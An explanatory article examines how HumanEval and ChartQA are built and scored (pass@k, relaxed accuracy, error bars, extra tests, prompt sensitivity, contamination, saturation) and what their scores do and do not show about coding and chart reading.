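# Limits of HumanEval and ChartQA as measures of multimodal reasoning and code generation in AI systems

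## What do HumanEval and ChartQA ask a model to do, and how are they scored?

HumanEval and ChartQA are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, measures whether a model can write short Python programs from a written description. ChartQA, which researchers at York University, Nanyang Technological University and Salesforce released in 2022, measures whether a model can answer short questions about pictures of charts. ChartQA requires a multimodal model, one that takes images as well as text as input, while HumanEval needs only text.

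People often treat HumanEval and ChartQA scores as broad measures of coding ability and visual reasoning. Much technical work requires both at once, along with other skills. For example, an engineer may look at a drawing, write an input file from it, and run that file through simulation software. How well the two scores measure the ability to do such a job depends on what the benchmark tasks contain and which answers count as correct.

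### HumanEval: writing a function from its description

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public GitHub code. Codex had seen a large fraction of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing programming exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories held answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces. The team therefore wrote 164 problems by hand, which reduced the chance that Codex had already seen them but didn't rule it out. The set is small for the field, with a download of about 84 kilobytes according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenAI HumanEval*.

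Each HumanEval problem consists of a function signature, a docstring, a reference solution and some tests. The signature names the function and its inputs. The docstring describes in English what the function should do, usually with a few example inputs and their expected outputs. The model receives only the signature and docstring and continues the text from there. Generation stops when the model begins something new, such as a second function or a class.

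In one problem from the paper, the model must write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. The first example in the docstring maps the list 5, 8, 7, 1 to 12, because Python counts positions from zero and the even positions therefore hold 5 and 7. A correct program fits on one line, but the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, had only a 17% chance of passing on a single attempt. Its chance was 90% on an easier problem, adding 1 to every number in a list, and 0.5% on a harder one, undoing a code that rotates letters in groups of three.

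The benchmark's software grades an answer by running the finished function against unit tests, which are small programs that call a function with a given input and check the result. The problems have 7.7 tests each on average, and a program has to pass all of its tests to count as correct. OpenAI's public grading software, *human-eval*, records each program as passed, failed or timed out.

The paper's appendix includes examples of the errors the tests catch. It shows eight attempts by Codex at a function that should decide whether a number is prime, three of which passed. Four of the five failures look reasonable at first because they loop over the possible divisors as they should, but they return "true" for the number 1.

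A generated program could alter files or connect to other machines, so Chen and colleagues ran every program in a sandbox, a sealed environment with emulated system resources and a firewall against outside connections. In the public software, OpenAI disabled the line that executes the programs to make users read the security warning before they switch it on.

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that comes from machine translation. But programs with very different text can compute the same thing. Codex's successful answer to the odd-numbers problem goes through every position and checks whether it is even, while the shorter program `sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)` picks out every second number directly. Both are correct, but they share little wording.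 A wrong program can also look almost identical to a correct one. Changing a single digit in the Codex version makes it use the odd positions instead, so it returns 1 rather than 12 for the first example.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they computed BLEU scores for Codex's programs. The scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They also argue that human developers already judge code by whether it passes tests. A handful of tests can still let a wrong program through, and later models may have seen the problems in training, but running tests is a clearly better way to grade code than matching text.

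### Pass@k: scoring a model that gives different answers each time

A language model usually generates text by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. Kulal and colleagues had used this measure in 2019 for programs written from pseudocode.

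To estimate pass@k, an evaluator generates n programs per problem, where n is larger than k, counts the number c that pass, and calculates how often a random choice of k programs from the n would include at least one that passes. This estimate is less noisy than one made by generating only k programs per problem (five for pass@5) and checking whether any of them passes. Chen and colleagues used n = 200.

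The formula follows from counting. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Since n − c programs failed, C(n − c, k) of the possible choices contain nothing but failures. The remaining choices contain at least one success, which gives

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for a single problem. If fewer than k programs failed, every choice includes a success and the value is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all 164 problems.

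Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is then 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Replacing p with the observed pass rate makes the result too low on average. When three of ten programs pass, for example, this method gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 for k = 5, more than eight points below the unbiased estimate. The curve flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. Chen and colleagues found that the shortfall persists even when n is more than five times k. It also shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that draws more samples would appear to have a better model.

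The counting formula avoids this. Any k programs chosen from the n are k independent attempts, so the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of such choices in which every program fails, so its expected value is also (1 − p)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues prove this with algebra. The count c follows a binomial distribution, and the identity C(n, i) × C(n − i, k) = C(n, k) × C(n − k, i) cancels the denominator, leaving (1 − p)ᵏ multiplied by binomial probabilities that add up to 1. The formula is therefore unbiased, which means it is right on average over repeated runs, but the estimate of 0.917 from a single run of ten programs may still be well off.

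The combinations can be very large numbers (C(200, 100) has 59 digits), so the software multiplies a series of small factors instead. In the example above, the product is (1 − 5/8) × (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10), which is again 0.083. OpenAI's software does not report pass@k when there are fewer than k programs per problem, because no unbiased estimate exists.

The choice of k changes what the score means. Pass@1 is close to the experience of a person who makes one request and uses the result. Pass@100 describes someone who can generate a hundred programs and already has the tests to pick out a good one. In the 2021 results, Codex with 12 billion parameters solved 28.8% of the problems at pass@1 and 72.3% at pass@100, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of the time, solved none. A version of Codex trained further on standalone functions solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests were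 used to choose from a hundred programs, and 44.5% when the program with the highest average probability under the model was chosen instead.

These results are too old to describe present models, but they illustrate that an average success rate doesn't show how much difficulty varies between problems. If every problem had been equally hard for Codex, with a 28.8% chance of success per attempt, a hundred attempts at each would have solved practically all of them. Codex solved only 72.3%, because nearly every attempt failed on many problems.

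### ChartQA: answering a question about a picture

Masry, Do and colleagues (2022) built ChartQA to test models on charts and questions closer to those people meet outside a laboratory. Earlier datasets mostly used charts that researchers had drawn with software for the purpose, with questions filled in from templates. The answers often came from a short fixed list, such as "yes", "no" or the labels on an axis.

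ChartQA takes its charts from the statistics platform Statista, the Pew Research Center, the website Our World in Data, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that publishes economic data. The collection includes bar, line and pie charts, and most are bar charts. Of the 4,804 charts with human-written questions, 3,114 are bar charts, 1,032 are line charts and 658 are pie charts.

One example in the ChartQA paper is a line chart of opinions about Brazil's economy. One question asks in which year opinions diverged the most. To find the answer, 2015, a reader has to compare two lines year by year and pick the largest gap. Another question asks for the peak of the orange line, which is 87. The reader has to find the line by its color and then read its highest value.

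Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote 9,608 of the questions, two for each chart. The researchers told them to focus on compositional and visual questions. Compositional questions need at least two operations, such as taking a difference and then finding a maximum. Visual questions refer to the chart's appearance, such as a color or the tallest bar. The researchers later sorted a random sample of 300 questions and found that 43.0% were only compositional, 33.3% were both compositional and visual, 10.7% were only visual, and 13.0% only required looking up a value. About 76% therefore needed at least two operations.

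A second worker then answered each question independently. The two answers matched exactly in 61.04% of cases. Many of the mismatches were differences in form, such as "3$" and "3 dollars". When the researchers checked 500 cases by hand and allowed for such variants and for typing errors, agreement rose to 78.55%. The remaining disagreement, on roughly one question in five, suggests that some of the questions are hard to answer or open to more than one reading. It is not an error rate for the published answers, because the researchers settled mismatches themselves.

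T5, a language model from Google, generated the other 23,111 questions from the short written summaries that accompany Statista's charts. It picked possible answers out of the summaries and wrote questions to fit them. Some made no sense as chart questions, such as one asking which province includes Cape Town, so the researchers discarded any question whose answer did not appear in the chart's data table. In a check of 1,250 of the remaining questions, 86.64% were complete, answerable and correct. The researchers removed invalid questions from the test set by hand. The data-table filter also removed most questions that require sums or differences, since those answers are usually not in the table, and left mostly simple lookups.

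The test set has 1,250 human-written questions about 625 charts and 1,250 machine-generated questions about 987 charts. A model's overall ChartQA score is its accuracy on all 2,500, which equals the average of its accuracy on the two halves. The human-written half is much harder. The best system in the 2022 paper scored 40.1% on it and 63.6% on the machine-generated half, for 51.8% overall. The overall score hides this gap, so it is worth looking for the separate scores. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still reports both along with the average.

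The systems of 2022 first extracted a data table from the chart image, then answered the question from the table, in some cases also using features from the image. One such system, VisionTaPas, scored 45.5% with the extracted table and 61.8% when the researchers supplied the chart's underlying table. These scores are now outdated. By April 2025, *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) cited 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

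### Relaxed accuracy: how close is close enough?

ChartQA uses a scoring rule called relaxed accuracy. A numerical answer is correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer, while a text answer must match it exactly.

For the orange line that peaks at 87, 5% of the reference answer is 4.35, so any answer from 82.65 to 91.35 gets full credit and any other answer gets none.

The margin comes from *PlotQA*, an older set of chart questions by Methani, Ganguly and colleagues (2019), who considered an exact match too strict for decimal values. Their test with human readers supports this view. People answered 80.47% of a sample of questions correctly, and most of their errors came from imprecise readings, even with the 5% margin. Masry, Do and colleagues adopted the margin to allow for small errors in the automatic extraction of data from the image. It matters less for a chart that has its values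 printed on it.

Because the margin is a percentage, it allows smaller errors when the correct answer is smaller. If the correct answer is 3 bars, the rule accepts values from 2.85 to 3.15, so 3 is the only whole number that passes. If the correct count is 20 or more, an answer that is off by one passes. If the correct answer is 0, the margin is also 0.

If a grader applies ChartQA's 5% margin to the answer 2015, every year from 1915 to 2115 counts as correct. For the question about diverging opinions on Brazil's economy, the rule would then accept any year on the chart. *ChartQAPro*, a later benchmark partly by the same researchers, keeps the 5% margin for other numbers but requires an exact match for years. It also gives partial credit for text answers that are nearly right, whereas ChartQA's rule can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

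### How much of a score is luck?

A model that scores 95% on HumanEval has solved about 156 of 164 problems. On another 164 problems of the same kind, it would probably score a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how far the observed score typically lies from the score on the whole pool. When each task is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the score and n is the number of questions.

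The standard error of a 95% score on HumanEval's 164 problems is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 164), or about 1.7 percentage points. For a 90% score on ChartQA's 2,500 questions, it is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 2,500), or 0.6 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 91.7% to 98.3% for the HumanEval score and from 88.8% to 91.2% for the ChartQA score.

HumanEval is too coarse to compare good models precisely. Each problem is worth 0.6 points, so a gap between 93% and 96% is about five problems. Comparing the models' results problem by problem is more precise, since models tend to find the same problems hard and some of the random variation cancels out. Even with this method, two models that score 83.6% and 86.7% on HumanEval in an invented example of Miller's are too close to separate, because the interval for the difference runs from −7.2 to +1.0 points,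 which includes zero.

Generating 200 programs per problem gives a more precise estimate of how the model does on HumanEval's 164 problems, but it does not remove the error that comes from testing on only those problems.

The simple formula is also less reliable for small benchmarks and for scores near 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many small benchmarks and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. For a model that solves all 164 HumanEval problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, wrongly implying no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 97.7% to 100% for a perfect HumanEval score, and from 90.7% to 97.5% for 156 of 164.

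The calculation above treats ChartQA's 2,500 questions as independent, but the human-written half has two questions per chart, and a model that misreads a chart may well get both wrong. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a standard correction for this on other benchmarks. If each source supplies m questions, and results on questions from the same source have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 for variants of the same school mathematics problem, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project.

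For a score of 90% on the 1,250 human-written questions, the simple standard error is 0.85 points. With two questions per chart, the lower of Qiu's correlations would hardly change this error, and the higher one would raise it to about 1.1 points. The correlation for charts is probably between the two. At either value, the error is small and ChartQA is more precise than HumanEval.

Published comparisons often leave out this arithmetic. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for such calculations, re-analyzes a public comparison of several models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant. Error bars account for chance in the choice of similar questions, but they don't measure whether those questions resemble a user's task. The HumanEval problems, for example, are not a random sample of the work that programmers do.

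### Three features

The engineer's job at the start of this section has three features that a benchmark may or may not include. Image input means the model has to take information from a picture. Executable output means the answer is a program or an input file, which the grader judges by running it. An external solver is separate software, such as an optimizer or a structural analysis program, that computes a result from a formal description.

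HumanEval scoring runs the code a model writes rather than only comparing text, but the problems include no images. ChartQA asks questions about images of charts, and the answers are numbers or short pieces of text. A model may write a small program to reach an answer, but ChartQA scoring checks only the answer and doesn't run any code.

Neither HumanEval nor ChartQA uses an external solver. HumanEval's Python interpreter only carries out the method the model wrote, whereas a solver supplies its own method and needs a correct statement of the problem. *MM-OptBench* (2026), for example, does use a solver. The model has to turn text and images into a formal optimization problem, and running the solver on that problem shows whether the formulation is right.

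No problem in HumanEval or ChartQA requires a model to read a value from a picture and use it in a program, so high scores on both are not evidence that a model can do this.

| Benchmark | Image input | Executable output | External solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | No | Yes: a Python function, run against unit tests | No |
| ChartQA | Yes: a picture of a chart | No: a number or short text, compared with a reference answer | No |

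## Does a high HumanEval score mean that the code is correct?

A high HumanEval score means that most of a model's programs passed the benchmark's tests. It doesn't guarantee that those programs are correct, because there are few tests and some wrong programs pass them. The score can also depend on how the problems are worded and whether they were in the model's training data. The strongest models now score so close to 100% that it is hard to tell them apart by their scores.

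### A wrong program that passes

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) describes a mistake ChatGPT made on problem 58 of HumanEval. The function must return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program found the shared elements and sorted them, but its last line converted the sorted list to a set, a Python collection that removes duplicates without preserving the order of its elements.

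The program still passed HumanEval's tests, but only by luck. Given the lists 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, for example, it correctly returned 2, 3. The standard version of Python arranges a small set of whole numbers by their remainders after division by 8, which happens to put 2 and 3 in order. When Liu and colleagues used 6, 8, 1 as both lists, the program returned 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8, because 8 has a remainder of 0 and so comes first.

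### How EvalPlus creates more tests

To find such errors, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, software that generates extra tests for an existing benchmark. They used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems. EvalPlus works on each problem in four steps:

1. It shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asks for new inputs that might expose errors. Three such prompts yield about 30 "seed" inputs. A language model is useful here because some functions need inputs with a particular structure, such as a palindrome, which a random generator would rarely produce.
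2. It picks a seed at random and changes it in a way that suits its data type. A number goes up or down by 1. A list loses an item, repeats one or gains an altered copy of one. Each valid new input joins the pool of seeds, so later changes build on earlier ones. This adds about 1,000 inputs without the cost of asking ChatGPT for each.
3. It discards inputs that the function was never meant to handle. Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions for 83 of the problems, such as a rule that n must be greater than 0.
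4. It runs the model's program and the reference solution on every remaining input. If the two outputs ever differ, the program fails.

HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per problem. For the original HumanEval, Liu and colleagues count an average of 9.6, while Chen and colleagues reported 7.7. The 9.6 average depends heavily on four simple problems that check a program against many random inputs. Liu and colleagues count each of these problems as having more than 100 tests, and their average without the four is 7.3.

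Comparing outputs only works if the reference solution is right, and Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. Problem 124, for example, asks whether a date is valid. The reference solution lacked a pair of brackets, which made it reject the 31st of every month. None of the original tests revealed the error, but EvalPlus would have failed correct programs if it had used this solution as its standard. The team therefore rewrote all 164 solutions.

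### How much did the scores fall?

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost every score was lower on HumanEval+. GPT-4 appeared to have solved 145 problems, but its programs for 20 of them were wrong, so its score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. When the models generated their programs by random sampling, the largest relative drop was 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100.

The paper also reports that the ranking of models changed, but the evidence is weaker. When each model wrote one program per problem by always choosing the most probable next piece of text, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied at 73.2% on the original tests. On HumanEval+, WizardCoder-CodeLlama led by 64.6% to 63.4%, a difference of two problems. With random sampling, ChatGPT was well ahead on both versions, by 62.5% to 54.5% on HumanEval+. Another open model, Phind-CodeLlama, overtook ChatGPT in the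 single-program comparison, but by only six problems. With random sampling, Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead on the original tests.

Even 764 tests cannot prove that a program works for every input, and they check only its output, so a program can pass them and still be insecure. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) measured a HumanEval+ score of 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a separate set of 470 Python tasks, code-analysis software flagged at least one security issue in 42.7% of the model's answers. Such software raises false alarms and misses real flaws, so this figure is only a rough guide.

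### Does the wording matter?

Users word the same task differently and make typing errors, but HumanEval has only one description of each problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, altered the prompts in ten ways. They put typos or synonyms into function names, variable names and descriptions. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the descriptions or try to make them more accurate, and added or removed examples. They gave the resulting 12,834 variants to five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters.

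The best of the five, from DeepSeek, scored 68.0% with the original prompts. Eight of the ten strategies lowered its score and two raised it. It scored 60.1% on paraphrased descriptions, 56.3% without examples, and 70.1% with synonyms for variable names.

Some of these drops may occur because the new prompt contains less information. One original description specifies the numbers "from 0 to n, including n", while its paraphrase leaves out "including n", so the model has to infer from the example that n is included. Adding detail can also help. For a function that lists all the prefixes of a string, adding "avoid the empty string" raised the share of correct programs from three in ten to six in ten.

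Wang and colleagues argue that testing with a single prompt wording can also rank models unfairly. CodeLlama led CodeGen by 22.0% to 21.8% on the original prompts, but CodeGen led by 26.2% to 26.0% when each model received credit for its best variants. Both gaps are too small to be good evidence that either model is better. Picking the best of several noisy results would also raise a score even if the wording had no effect.

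Newer models show the same sensitivity, though to different degrees. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with 27 combinations of output format, assigned role and urgency. The most urgent version described a production outage and threatened job losses. The gap between the best and worst combinations was 6.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 14.6 points for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. It was 31.7 points for o3-mini, mostly because the model scored 59.8% with the plain prompt and at least 77% with every other combination.

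A difference of a few points between two published scores may therefore come from the prompts. The original prompts are also all in English. *mHumanEval* (Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri, 2025) translates them into more than 200 languages, with expert human translations for 15.

### How do researchers detect contamination?

Contamination means that a benchmark's problems or answers appear in a model's training data. A contaminated model may score well by reproducing an answer instead of working it out.

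The most direct check is to search the training data. Looking for identical text is fast, but it misses copied programs whose variables have been renamed. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, therefore combined two measures. For each HumanEval solution, they found the 500 pieces of training code that needed the fewest character changes to match it. They then used Dolos, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names, to compare the structure of each piece with that of the solution. They counted a solution as seen by the model if either measure gave a perfect match.

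Outsiders usually can't search the training data of commercial models, so other methods test the model itself. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and an unusually low value suggests that the text was in the training data. Min-k% Prob uses only the least predictable words, since a text from the training data should contain few words that the model rates as very improbable. Both methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which some companies don't provide. A third method, CDD, needs only the model's answers. It collects 50 randomly sampled answers to a prompt and counts how many nearly match the model's most probable answer, because many will if the model has memorized a solution.

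In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) tested these methods on small models that he had trained on HumanEval problems. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the training data for a model with 410 million parameters contained one copy of each problem, accuracy was 50% to 53% for CDD, 53% to 64% for perplexity, and 53% to 73% for Min-k% Prob. With ten copies, and training that adjusted all of the model's parameters, accuracy was 100% for perplexity and Min-k% Prob and 72% for CDD. For each method, Sela chose the cut-off that worked best on the same problems, so real accuracy would probably be lower. Larger models memorize more, which may make contamination easier to detect, but a negative result still doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test problems.

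### Have models seen the HumanEval problems?

Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand, but GitHub now has many copies of them. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) reports that a search of public repositories found every prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99.

HumanEval's problems have also reached training data. *The Stack* (2022), a paper about a large public collection of source code, reports finding HumanEval prompts in every Python training set its team used. Riddell and colleagues later searched Python files from the Stack and found perfect matches for 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions, even though a filter had already removed exact copies of the benchmark's text. They found matches for 12.2% in the Pile, another public collection. The evidence for commercial models is less direct. The *Data Contamination Report from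 the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a register of reported contamination, lists HumanEval for GPT-3.5-turbo. When Matton and colleagues gave an unnamed commercial system parts of HumanEval prompts that left the task unclear, it returned the benchmark's exact solution.

The effect of this overlap on scores is harder to determine. When Riddell and colleagues removed the matched problems, the score of StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, fell from 30.5% to 22.6%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the removed problems were easier, since short, simple solutions are more likely to appear in the training data by chance.

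On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, Riddell and colleagues found that StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, did better on problems that had matches in the Stack. Models trained on the Pile generally did worse on those same problems, so the problems were probably not easier. The comparison is less informative for HumanEval because many of its problems have matches in both collections.

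An experiment by Matton and colleagues gives clearer evidence of inflated scores. They trained the model Command R further on a popular set of coding exercises with AI-written answers, many of them similar to HumanEval problems. Its HumanEval score rose by 9%, but its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems that the team wrote, didn't change. The LBPP problems are harder, so a small improvement at easy tasks might not show up there, but the extra training helped more with HumanEval than with new problems.

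Other benchmarks provide some of the missing evidence, though their results may not apply to HumanEval. *MHPP* (2024) reports that a detection tool flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test problems. But MBPP's writers were allowed to use material from the internet, whereas HumanEval's problems were new when OpenAI released them.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on data that included copies of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero, which suggests that the models had only memorized the text. The DeepSeek model in the study by Wang and colleagues still scored 60.1% on paraphrased HumanEval problems, so word-for-word memory can't explain most of its score. However, a larger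 model may recognize a reworded problem and recall the solution.

### Does HumanEval still separate current models?

Kadam's October 2026 review includes HumanEval+ scores for four current models. It also tests them on problems from Codeforces programming contests held after July 1, 2026, which is later than the training data of all four. The table shows the share of problems each model solved with a single program.

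| Model | HumanEval+ | Contests after July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (Google) | 89.2% | 23.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 81.3% | 21.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Gemma 4 31B by 42 points on the contests but by only 0.3 points on HumanEval+, which is about half a problem. HumanEval+ is therefore saturated for the strongest models. The original HumanEval must be at least as close to its ceiling, because any program that passes HumanEval+ has also passed the original tests. HumanEval+ still separates lower-scoring models. The smaller Gemma model and gpt-oss-120b, for example, are eight points apart.

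Kadam calls HumanEval+ "likely contaminated" and uses it only as a "legacy anchor", a link to older results. The contest scores alone don't prove contamination, because contest problems are also much harder.

In one of Kadam's tests of ways to improve generated code, Gemma 4 31B planned each program before writing it, and software chose the best of four attempts. The model's HumanEval+ score fell from 96.1% to 85.6%, while its contest score rose from 27.7% to 30.6%, an increase within the margin of error. The planning may have disrupted memorized answers, but a score of 96% also has much more room to fall than to rise. Kadam concludes that the data aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

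### What is HumanEval still good for?

Many of HumanEval's weaknesses as a benchmark arise because people used it to measure general programming ability long after models had become good at the short functions Chen and colleagues designed it to test.

HumanEval still takes little compute and is easy to repeat because its problems are short and fixed and its grading is automatic. This allowed Jadhav and colleagues to run all 164 problems under 27 conditions on five models. The extra tests need not add much computation either. Liu and colleagues made a reduced version of HumanEval+ with about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its 76.2% on the full version.

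HumanEval+ can also detect smaller changes than the contest problems can. When Kadam compared two techniques on the same model, the margin of error was 1.4 to 4.6 points on HumanEval+ and 5.7 to 6.3 points on the contest problems. However, some of this precision comes from saturation, since results vary less when a model solves nearly every problem.

HumanEval is most useful for small models, which still score well below 100%. The five models Wang and colleagues tested scored between 7.9% and 68.0% on the original prompts. Matton and colleagues found a strong correlation between HumanEval and LBPP scores across 28 models and still consider HumanEval a valuable signal. The rankings agreed less closely among the top models, where Mistral Large ranked first on HumanEval but fifth on LBPP. A developer training a small model can still use HumanEval+ to check whether a new version writes basic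 functions better than the last one, provided they have searched the training data for the problems.

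## Does a high ChartQA score mean that a model can read charts?

A high ChartQA score shows that a model can usually find information in an ordinary bar, line or pie chart and do simple arithmetic with it. However, most ChartQA charts display their values as text, so a model can often answer without judging the height of a bar or the position of a line. Models have scored much lower on charts without printed values, although the gap is smaller for some newer models.

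### Reading, estimating and calculating

A model may need three skills to answer a ChartQA question. It may have to read text, such as a label or a printed number. It may have to estimate a value from the length of a bar, the position of a line or the size of a slice. It may also have to calculate, for example by subtracting one value from another.

Suppose a question asks for the difference between two bars with values of 43 and 31. On an annotated chart, which displays its values as text, the model can read the two numbers and subtract. On an unannotated chart, it first has to work out each value from the axis. If the top of one bar is three tenths of the way from the 40 mark to the 50 mark, its value is 40 + 0.3 × 10, or 43.

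Small errors in these estimates can become a large error in the answer. If a model estimates the taller bar 2% too high and the shorter one 2% too low, it gets 43.86 − 30.38 = 13.48 instead of 12. Both estimates are well within ChartQA's 5% margin, but its answer is 12% too high and counts as wrong.

*In-Depth and In-Breadth* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that most ChartQA images are annotated. A model can therefore skip the estimation step on most of them, though it still has to pick the right number. *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two models picked the wrong one. The chart showed what American leisure travelers did abroad, and the question asked for the share who went shopping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 answered 0.411, the value for visiting historical locations, in all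 ten attempts. The correct answer was 0.763.

### What happens without the printed values?

Researchers can test estimation directly by drawing the same data twice, once with printed values and once without. Zhang, Yang and colleagues started from 1,000 small data tables, each with at most five data points, and drew every table as 14 kinds of chart. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, wrote ten tasks for each table, such as retrieving a value, finding the maximum or putting the data in order. It worked from the table rather than the picture, so errors in reading charts could not affect the reference answers. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and the researchers found its grading 99% accurate when they checked a sample by hand.

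GPT-4o's accuracy on bar charts fell from 85.0% to 53.4% when the charts had no printed values. The average drop across bar, line and scatter charts was 31.8 percentage points. Clutter can't explain the drop, because the charts had few data points.

A small drop isn't always a good sign. ChartAssistant, a model trained specifically on charts, lost less than three points on each chart type, but it had scored only 36.6% on annotated bar charts to begin with.

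To find the source of the errors, the researchers also covered one small region of a chart at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. This showed which parts of the chart the answer depended on. On 100 unannotated bar charts, the open model InternVL2 gave 46 wrong values. In 34 of those cases it had relied on the right parts of the chart, so its main difficulty was matching the bar to the axis rather than finding the bar.

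*ChartBench* (Xu, Du et al., 2023) had already compared charts of the same data with and without printed values. The benchmark covers 42 kinds of chart, and about three quarters of its test charts have no printed values. GPT-4o correctly answered 74.0% of the questions asking for a number when values were printed and 32.5% when they weren't. On questions that compared two values, it scored 72.5% with printed values and 80.0% without. Most of its scores are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a sample of only about 40 questions per group, so the improvement may be chance. But it makes sense that comparisons would suffer less, because a model can see which of two bars is taller without knowing either value.

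*ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap on ChartBench, where GPT-4o scored 94.3% on annotated charts and 36.2% on unannotated ones. However, the charts in the two groups were not matched pairs, and the unannotated group included difficult types such as radar charts and three-dimensional bars. Some of the gap probably comes from these differences.

| GPT-4o's accuracy | With printed values | Without printed values | Same data in both? |
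|---|---|---|---|
| Bar charts (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) | 85.0% | 53.4% | Yes |
| Line charts (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 42.8% | Yes |
| Scatter charts (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) | 75.1% | 41.2% | Yes |
| ChartBench number questions (Xu and colleagues) | 74.0% | 32.5% | Yes |
| ChartBench questions of two types (Kaur and colleagues) | 94.3% | 36.2% | No |

*ChartAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) reports a similar test, which used 300 pairs of charts and questions from ChartBench with the printed values removed from the charts. Accuracy dropped sharply for the general-purpose models and least for a system with measuring tools.

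GPT-4o is an old model, and it may have relied unusually heavily on printed values. Wang, Wang and colleagues also compared accuracy on ChartBench's number questions for annotated and unannotated charts. The gap was 53.7 points for GPT-4o but only 17.6 points for Qwen3-VL, a newer open model from Alibaba.

### How accurately do people estimate?

In *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built CRBench, a set of 2,453 questions about charts with no printed values. They drew most of the charts with code, but 352 of the questions are about real charts from sources such as Statista. To count as correct, an answer has to be within 2% of the true value, a margin the team chose after studying how accurately people estimate.

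People scored 78.6% on CRBench, missing the 2% margin on about a fifth of the questions. GPT-4o scored 21.7%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.3%, and a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters scored 66.3%. These results show that a small model can be far better than a larger one at estimating values. CRBench has no annotated versions of its charts, so the results don't show how much the lack of annotations lowered each score.

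The gap between people and models depended heavily on the type of chart. On computer-drawn line charts, people scored 93.7% and Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.4%. On radar charts, which arrange several axes around a center, people scored 84.0% and Qwen2.5-VL scored 26.9%.

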